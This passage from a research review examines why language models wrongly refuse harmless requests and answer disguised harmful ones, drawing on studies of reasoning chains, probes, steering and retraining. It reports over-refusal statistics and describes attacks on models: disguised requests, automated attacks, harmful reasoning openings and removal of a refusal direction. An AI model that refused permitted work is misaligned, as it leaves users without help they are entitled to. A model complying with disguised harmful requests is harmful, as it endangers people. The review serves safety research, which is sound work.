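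Error rates also barely changed when Ri and colleagues forced the models to keep reasoning past the point where they would normally have stopped. Adding a short sentence about safety at the start of the reasoning did have an effect, which was large in some models. The share of harmful requests that Olmo-3-7B-Think answered fell from 70.6% to 30.7%, but the share of harmless requests it refused rose from 21.2% to 49.1%. The opening of the reasoning can evidently push a model towards refusal, but here it did so for harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

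### Different chains of thought for the same request

Yamaguchi and colleagues (ICML 2026) appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that the outcome depends partly on the chain of thought the model happens to write. Their main set contained 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts from five benchmarks, and they added 500 borderline prompts for this analysis. For each prompt, each of four open models wrote five chains of thought and then five replies from each chain, for up to 25 replies.

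A judge model scored each reply from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. The researchers measured how much the scores varied across all replies to a prompt and among replies from a single chain. Suppose a prompt has two chains, and every reply from one scores 0 while every reply from the other scores 1. The standard deviation across all replies is 0.5, but within each chain it is 0, so the choice of chain accounts for all the variation. The table shows the averages across prompts.

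| Model | Standard deviation across all replies to a prompt | Standard deviation within one chain |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Fixing the chain reduced the variation in every model, but part of that reduction comes from the calculation itself. Suppose a model refuses 24 times out of 25 and answers once by chance. The standard deviation across all 25 replies is 0.196. Within the chain that produced the odd reply it is 0.4, and within the other four it is 0, which averages 0.08. Averaging within chains has cut the standard deviation by more than half, even though the chains made no difference.

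Individual prompts give clearer evidence. For one prompt, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B wrote five reasoning chains, and ten replies were sampled from each. All the replies from two chains were fully compliant, and all those from the other three were refusals. Such a clean split would practically never occur by chance.

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested where in a reasoning chain the outcome settles. For each of two models, they chose 32 prompts whose outcomes varied greatly between chains but hardly at all within them. They kept the first sentence of a chain and had the model write the rest ten times, then did the same with the first two sentences, and so on. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, most of the variation disappeared within the first few sentences, often after the first. In GPT-OSS-20B, it shrank more gradually over the course of the reasoning.

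For the DeepSeek model, they then tested opening sentences that meant almost the same thing. For a request about fraud, the average compliance score over 15 replies was 0.98 with one opening and 0.00 with another. The openings differed mainly in whether they mentioned that someone was asking, and those that did usually led to a refusal. The same sentences had broadly similar effects in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, another model distilled from the larger DeepSeek-R1.

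These openings are evidence against a simple version of the category hypothesis. The topic, task and specifics of the request were identical each time, but the outcomes were opposite. For prompts like these, the model can still either comply or refuse after reading the request, and a small difference in what it writes next determines which it does.

The contrast between the two models may come from their training. The DeepSeek model learned by imitating another model's chains of thought, and the researchers suggest that it may have learned to write text that looks like deliberation but doesn't fully work as deliberation. GPT-OSS-20B was explicitly trained to reason about safety rules. But it is also much larger, so the comparison can't separate the effect of training from that of size.

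### Fitting the two studies together

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of models and prompts. The two studies' main tests share only Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, the two models whose outcomes varied least in Yamaguchi and colleagues' tests. If every prompt's outcome were either fixed or a coin toss, GPT-OSS-20B's standard deviation of 0.045 would mean that about 9% of prompts were coin tosses, compared with about 42% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. These estimates are rough because the scores also reflect how specific and convincing an answer is, but they suggest that most of GPT-OSS-20B's outcomes are fairly predictable from the prompt, as Ri and colleagues found.

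The sentence-by-sentence tests, by contrast, used only prompts with unusually variable outcomes, so they show how an undecided outcome gets settled but can't be used to estimate how often outcomes are undecided.

The studies also held different things fixed. Ri and colleagues tested partial chains starting at 20% of the reasoning, when the opening sentence was already in place, so their result is compatible with a decisive first sentence. Comparing reasoning on with reasoning off doesn't isolate the opening either, because it adds or removes the whole chain. GPT-OSS-20B's gradual change is harder to reconcile with a decisive first sentence, but it was measured on 32 prompts selected for their variability, while Ri and colleagues averaged over a broad set.

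Even when a probe predicts refusals well, chance may also decide some of them. Before a model writes anything, its activations are the same every time it receives the same prompt. A probe at that point can therefore only estimate how likely a refusal is, not which of five chains will end in one. If 90% of prompts had a settled outcome and the rest were coin tosses, even a perfect reading of the model's state would predict only 95% of individual outcomes correctly. Ri and colleagues' probe was less accurate than that, and its errors could come from its own limits or from outcomes that were still open.

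Direct evidence shows that an early signal and an influential opening can coexist in the same model. Ri and colleagues measured how well activations at each point in the reasoning separated eventual refusals from eventual answers. The separation was high at the first token, fell during the reasoning and rose again at the end. In a supplementary analysis, they also found this pattern in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, where a single opening sentence could reverse the outcome.

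### Whether the early signal causes the outcome

Ri and colleagues can predict outcomes with a probe, but they did not test whether changing the activation it uses would change the outcome. Yamaguchi and colleagues chose the opening sentence themselves, so their evidence that the opening matters is causal. They also removed a refusal direction taken from the tokens just before the reasoning. This made all four models answer more harmful requests, though the effect was less reliable than in models that don't reason. But they removed the direction from every token, including the reasoning tokens, so the test doesn't isolate the moment before the model starts to write.

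Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied a similar question using a harmless decision, whether to call an external tool. In Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, a probe predicted the choice before the first token of reasoning with an AUROC above 0.90 on both benchmarks. Steering with a direction taken from that point reversed between 7% and 79% of the choices, depending on the model and benchmark, while steering with an unrelated direction reversed none.

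When steering changed a model's decision, the model often used its reasoning to justify the new decision rather than challenge it. When a user asked Qwen3-4B to play a song and the only available tool set the volume, the unmodified model explained that it could not play music. The steered model reasoned that it should set the volume to 100. Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal about "creating explosives" was similar, since its explanation fitted the decision to refuse better than it fitted the request.

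These results make it plausible that a decision can shape the reasoning that follows, but they don't establish whether this happens in refusals. The researchers also kept steering while the models wrote, so some of the effect may have come from changing the reasoning directly.

Activations and written reasoning seem to reinforce each other in refusals. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) steered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B away from refusal. Steering worked least well when the model had to keep its original reasoning, better when it had no reasoning, and best when it could write new reasoning while being steered. The new reasoning still had some effect after the steering stopped, so this model's written reasoning can help determine whether it refuses. The researchers tested only this model and did not establish which parts of the reasoning mattered.

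A decision can also appear to change at the end of the reasoning. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that, in reasoning models that do poorly on safety tests, a probe's refusal score stays high through most of the reasoning and then drops sharply just before the reply. Phi and Qwen3 reasoning models show little or no drop. The probe was trained on refusals of harmful requests and answers to ordinary ones, so its high score during the reasoning may partly reflect recognition of harm rather than an intention to refuse. If so, these models recognise the harm, but that recognition stops influencing them as the reply begins, much as happens when role-play disguises a request.

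### A decision that follows a full reading

The timing of the early signal also matters for the category hypothesis. Ri and colleagues trained separate probes at 20 evenly spaced points, from the start of the user's text to the end of the input. In all four models, the probes predicted the outcome only weakly over most of the input, and their accuracy rose sharply near the end. Judging by the probes, the decision usually comes after the model has read the whole request but before the reasoning.

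This counts against the idea that a model commits to refusing as soon as an alarming topic appears. If models often did that, the outcome should become predictable soon after a word like "bomb" or "kill", whatever came next. The test is not conclusive, because a given point falls on a different kind of word in each request, which makes any signal there harder to detect. A model also does not have to keep a running verdict at every token if it can gather the relevant information at the end.

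A model could process every detail of a request and still give the topic more weight than everything else, as the toy model does with category-heavy weights. The probe can't show whether this happens, because Ri and colleagues trained it to predict refusal, not to identify a category. If a model refused most requests about weapons and answered most requests about cooking, a probe that detected only the topic would predict its behaviour well.

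Testing a probe on pairs of requests about the same topic would distinguish these possibilities. A probe that relied on the topic alone would do no better than chance at predicting which request in a pair the model will refuse, while one that detected the result of weighing the specifics would remain accurate. Sampling several chains of thought for each request would then show whether the reasoning corrects errors caused by the topic.

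## What retraining shows about the cause of the errors

If models make refusal errors because training taught them to link refusal to coarse cues, training in which the correct response depends on the specifics of the request should reduce over-refusal without increasing under-refusal. Several groups have retrained models in ways that test this.

A drop in over-refusal is, by itself, weak evidence about what caused the errors. In the toy model with category-heavy weights, raising the threshold for refusal from 0.5 to 0.6 fixes the wrong refusal, which scores 0.56, and the model still refuses the openly harmful request, which scores 0.92. But the weights haven't changed. The model is only more permissive, and it would now answer a disguised harmful request that scored 0.55. Moving the threshold can't reduce both wrong refusals and wrong answers, so experiments need to test disguised requests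 as well to be informative.

### How a stock refusal could teach a shortcut

Safety training data typically pairs many different harmful requests with nearly the same opening, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't", and mixes these pairs with ordinary requests and answers. To predict that opening, the model only has to distinguish harmful requests from ordinary ones. Any word or topic that appears only in the harmful requests is enough to do this, so training doesn't require the model to use the specifics of a request.

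This shortcut is less useful for predicting an explanation. To write that counterfeiting money is illegal, the model has to use the fact that the request was about counterfeiting.

*Refuse without Refusal* (September 2026) tests this idea by splitting each safety reply into a stock refusal and a rationale. The researchers fine-tuned four base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests, varying only the replies to the harmful requests. The table gives results for two of the models. Each cell shows the percentage of requests answered in two test sets. The harmful requests come from AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, and the harmless ones that sound risky come from XSTest and OKTest.

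| Training reply to harmful requests | Llama-3.1-8B, harmful | Llama-3.1-8B, harmless | Mistral-7B, harmful | Mistral-7B, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal and rationale | 2 / 2 | 39 / 41 | 1 / 0 | 49 / 55 |
| Stock refusal only | 3 / 2 | 48 / 44 | 5 / 1 | 56 / 53 |
| Rationale only | 2 / 6 | 71 / 60 | 4 / 6 | 75 / 77 |
| Rationale in general terms | 3 / 2 | 66 / 60 | 4 / 3 | 69 / 79 |
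| Rationale that names the requested action | 4 / 5 | 80 / 72 | 6 / 8 | 83 / 85 |

Leaving out the stock refusal greatly reduced over-refusal, while answers to harmful requests rose by at most 6 percentage points. A general drop in caution probably doesn't explain these changes, because it should also have increased answers to harmful requests on four further test sets, which include disguised requests. On those sets, Llama answered an average of 20% of the harmful requests after training on rationales alone and 21% after training on both rationales and the stock refusal. Mistral answered 15% and 16%.

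The last two rows are the closest test of whether attention to specifics helps. Compared with giving a general rationale, naming the requested action increased the share of harmless requests answered by 6 to 14 points, but made results on harmful requests 1 to 5 points worse.

The wording of the refusal seems to matter less than whether it is always the same. When the researchers began every rationale with "Thank you for asking!" instead, Llama answered only 44% of the XSTest questions and 46% of the OKTest ones, almost as few as with the stock refusal. Using 15 different refusals raised both figures to 55%. A fixed opening that appears only in replies to harmful requests probably leads the model to complete such a reply, whatever the wording.

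Another experiment links the errors to particular words. The researchers added the stock refusal to about 51 of the 256 training replies, only where the harmful request contained a chosen word. They trained one version of the model for each of five words and tested the versions on 50 harmless questions per word. With "shoot" as the chosen word, the share of "shoot" questions answered fell from 88% to 72%, while the other versions stayed at 88% or above. The drops for "steal", "drug" and "kill" were 12, 10 and 6 points. For "money", the share fell from 60% to 36%, but the other four versions also fell to 42%, a difference of only three questions.

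This favours the explanation that refusal errors are caused by particular words rather than by the topic of the request. For example, a question about where to shoot a good photo and a question about shooting someone have a word in common, even though they are about different topics.

The researchers also checked which words most affected the model's uncertainty about its first token. For 79 XSTest questions, they judged these words informative in 78 cases after training on rationales alone, but in 7 after training on both parts. In 48 of the other 72 cases, the model depended on risky-sounding words.

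A similar difference appeared without retraining. The researchers gave the base models five example exchanges, two of them about safety. Llama answered 81% of the XSTest questions when the safety examples contained only rationales, and 52% when they also contained stock refusals. Since the weights were identical, the model could already handle many of these questions, and the stock refusals made it answer fewer of them.

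### Alarming words and chat formatting

Safety training can produce severe over-refusal in reasoning models too. In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on three sets of harmless requests. It refused 1.7% of them before standard reinforcement learning for safety and 74.3% afterwards. Ri and colleagues likewise found that several safety methods mainly shift reasoning models towards over-refusal.

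The order of events during training suggests why over-refusal rose. In the first 40 steps, the model's safety came to depend heavily on the chat formatting around the request. That dependence then weakened while over-refusal kept rising, which Liu and colleagues interpret as a shift from relying on formatting to relying on alarming words. After about 100 steps, the reward was close to its maximum, so the model had little left to learn from. A reward based only on whether the reply is safe is the same whether the model refused for a good reason or reacted to a word.

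To break the link between refusal and particular words, the researchers masked each word of a harmful request in turn and measured how much the probability of refusal changed. They then had GPT-4o write harmless requests containing the most influential words and trained the model to answer them. To break the link with formatting, they hid the formatting tokens from the model's attention and trained it to give the same safe reply. The table compares their method with standard reinforcement learning.

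| Model | Harmless requests refused, standard | Harmless requests refused, new method | Harmful requests blocked, standard | Harmful requests blocked, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 74.3% | 31.0% | 99.9% | 97.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 42.3% | 20.3% | 99.5% | 95.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.0% | 18.7% | 99.6% | 98.3% |

After retraining, all three models made fewer wrong refusals and blocked slightly fewer harmful requests. A higher threshold for refusing would have the same effects. But it would not explain the result of a separate test with three kinds of automated attack, in which the 7-billion-parameter model blocked 97.7%, up from 92.7% with the standard method.

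Removing one part of the method at a time shows that the two shortcuts cause different problems. Without the extra harmless requests, the same model still wrongly refused 70.0% of harmless requests. Without the formatting part, it wrongly refused only 28.7%, but taking away the chat formatting then lowered the share of harmful requests it blocked by 12.9 points, compared with 3.6 points for the full method. This is evidence against a single cause for both errors, at least in this model.

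The choice of words explains only part of the improvement. With supervised training, the extra requests cut wrong refusals from 48.7% to 28.0%. Requests built around randomly chosen words cut them to 35.3%, nearly two thirds of that reduction, but reduced safety more. Much of the benefit may therefore come from training the model on helpful answers to any risky-sounding requests.

The method also can't separate the effect of a request's words from the effect of its topic. A harmless counterpart to a request about hacking might ask how to defend against the same attack, which would keep both the topic and the vocabulary.

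### Separating harmful requests from their look-alikes

Lu and colleagues attribute over-refusal to similarity between requests, and in March 2026 they tested this by reducing the similarity. In their account, training a model to refuse request *x* affects another request *x*′ roughly as follows:

change in the chance of refusing *x*′ ∝ *K*(*x*′, *x*)

where *K* measures how similarly the two requests affect the model's parameters in training. Lu and colleagues found that *K* between harmful requests and their harmless look-alikes started high and stayed high during standard safety training.

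The researchers therefore added a stage before safety training, called contrastive refinement. It used 250 harmless XSTest questions and 500 harmful requests from another dataset. This stage trained the model to make activations at a middle layer more similar within each group and more different between the two groups. They then applied the same safety training as before.

After retraining, Qwen2.5-7B answered 71% of harmless OR-Bench requests, up from 34%, and Llama-3-8B answered 85%, up from 59%. Safety on harmful requests barely changed, going from 95% to 94% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 93% to 91% for Llama-3-8B. Qwen2.5-1.5B improved on both measures, with OR-Bench answers rising from 72% to 83% and safety from 72% to 81%.

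When the same XSTest questions were instead added to the ordinary training data, Qwen2.5-7B answered only 53% of the OR-Bench requests, and Llama-3-8B did not improve. Pushing the activations apart evidently did more than showing the models harmless examples.

It's less clear what the models learned to separate. The harmful and harmless requests were not minimal pairs and came from different sources, so the models could have learned to tell them apart by style. The models' high scores on XSTest itself are also weak evidence, because those questions were in the training data.

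Steering worked about as well as contrastive refinement in one model. Lu and colleagues used an existing steering method to edit the activations of the Qwen2.5-7B that had received only standard safety training. It also answered 71% of the OR-Bench requests, with safety at 93%, though a judge model preferred its replies less often. Over-refusal can therefore fall without training that separates the two groups, so the success of contrastive refinement doesn't establish that the groups' similarity caused the over-refusal.

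### Connecting the judgement of harm to refusal

Chua and colleagues' analysis of disguised requests suggested a different remedy, since some models registered harm without refusing. Their training method, HARC, tries to make the harmfulness and refusal directions active together. For a harmful request, Chua and colleagues add this penalty:

max(0, *m* − *p*_harm) + max(0, *m* − *p*_refusal)

*p*_harm and *p*_refusal measure how closely the model's activations point along the two directions, and *m* is the target for both. If *m* were 0.5 and a request scored 0.6 for harm but 0.1 for refusal, the penalty would be 0.4, all of it from the low refusal score. For harmless requests, the method penalises any positive value along either direction. It applies the same rules while the model is writing its reply.

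The researchers compared HARC with standard fine-tuning on the same requests. In the table, the results for disguised requests are averages over four kinds of disguise, and XSTest and CoCoNot measure wrong refusals.

| Model and training | Disguised harmful requests answered | XSTest refused | CoCoNot refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 43.0% | 10.9% | 7.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, standard fine-tuning | 15.7% | 23.9% | 27.5% |
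| Llama-3.1-8B, HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 63.2% | 9.1% | 9.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, standard fine-tuning | 25.7% | 33.9% | 40.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% | 4.2% |

Standard fine-tuning made the models refuse more requests of every kind. HARC reduced both wrongful refusals and failures to refuse, apart from a slight rise in errors on CoCoNot in Llama, so it did more than shift the threshold for refusing. It also avoided the large loss of correct refusals that came with Maskey and colleagues' task-specific steering.

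These results fit the idea that models judge harm reasonably well but do a poor job of turning that judgement into a decision. HARC succeeded without examples designed to teach the difference between a topic and its specifics. However, it also trains the harm signal itself, so the judgement may have improved too. HARC also includes a term, absent from standard fine-tuning, that keeps replies to harmless requests close to the original model's. That term could explain why over-refusal didn't rise, but not why refusals on XSTest fell well below the original level.

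HARC can strengthen a harm signal only if the model has one, so it should help least with disguised formats, which the models represented much like harmless requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 47% of reworded requests before HARC and 6% after, but its rate for a disguised format fell only from 35% to 29%. The prediction holds less well in Llama-3.1-70B, where the rate for the disguised format fell from 69% to 24%.

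### Rewarding the reasoning and the answer separately

If a coarse first impression causes the errors, better use of written reasoning might correct it. Kim and Kumar (2026) argue in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* that ordinary safety training discourages such reasoning. When one reward for a safe answer covers the whole output, the model has little incentive to explore a harmful reading of an ambiguous request before replying.

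Researchers trained SEAR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with different rewards for harmful and harmless requests. For harmful requests, they rewarded the reasoning for exploring the harmful reading, up to a cap, and the answer for being safe, applying each reward only to its own part of the text. For harmless requests, they rewarded helpfulness. When they applied the combined reward to the whole output, harmful reasoning spread to harmless requests and made the answers less helpful.

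SEAR scored 0.930 on a combined measure of safety and compliance. The same training with a reward for the answer alone scored 0.892, and competing rewards spread over the whole output scored 0.910. The measure is

√((*s*² + *c*²) / 2)

where *s* is the share of attacks the model resists and *c* is the share of harmless requests it answers. This formula favours lopsided results. A model with *s* = 1.0 and *c* = 0.8 scores 0.906, while one with 0.9 for both scores 0.900. A higher score therefore doesn't show that both errors became rarer.

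There is better evidence that SEAR depends less on how its reasoning begins. When Kim and Kumar replaced the start of the reasoning with harmful text, SEAR's answers scored 0.901 for safety on one set of harmful requests and 0.815 on another, compared with 0.869 and 0.769 for the model rewarded only for its answers. This suggests that SEAR has some ability to recover from a harmful line of thought. To avoid over-refusal, a model would instead need to answer a harmless request after first suspecting it, which this test didn't measure.

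### Judging the answer instead of the request

The methods described so far are meant to improve the choice between refusing and answering. In August 2025, OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* announced that GPT-5's training makes this choice less important by rewarding the model for giving as much help as it safely can.

The accompanying paper by Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), also titled *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, gives the reward as

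*r* = *h* · *s*

where *h* is how helpful the reply is and *s* is how safe it is, both from 0 to 1. With invented numbers, a complete but dangerous answer might have *h* = 1 and *s* = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal with *h* = 0.1 and *s* = 1 would earn 0.1, and safe general advice with *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1 would earn 0.6. Helpfulness includes useful alternatives and a clear explanation of why the model can't do more.

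Yuan and colleagues gave o3, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model trained to refuse, two differently worded requests for the same technical details about setting off pyrotechnics. In its reasoning, the model described one as a request for technical calculations, and it answered in full. It described the other as a request for dangerous instructions and refused. This is what the category hypothesis would predict, since the model sorted the requests differently even though the information requested was the same. It is only one example, though, and the written reasoning may not show what caused the decision.

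The researchers built two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training, and tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. Safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use requests, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Safety stayed about the same on clearly harmless and clearly malicious requests, with a small decline on malicious requests about illegal activities. Among safe replies, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale for malicious requests, but only slightly for harmless and dual-use ones.

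In a separate comparison, people rated 90% of the safe-completion version's replies as safe, against 87% for the other version. They found the safe-completion reply more helpful in 53% of cases and the other reply more helpful in 30%, with the rest tied. GPT-5 also scored higher than o3 on safety, by 9 points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones, but those models differ in many other ways.

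When safe-completion models gave unsafe replies, those replies tended to be less harmful. For biology prompts where a detailed answer could be dangerous, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

These are real improvements, but they don't require the model to understand requests any better. A model that sorted every question about explosives into one category could answer them all with general safety advice. Its replies would be safer than full answers and more helpful than bare refusals, even though it still ignored the specifics of each request. GPT-5's reply to the pyrotechnics request is somewhat like this, since it withheld the figures and offered general guidance that would apply to both a professional and an attacker.

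The reply also began with "Sorry" before offering help. This kind of training may explain why GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers.

OpenAI still includes safe completions in its safety testing, and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) both have sections on them. The first also covers agents. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and makes fewer unnecessary refusals. A simple change of threshold can't produce both improvements, but a comparison between two model generations doesn't show which change in training produced them.
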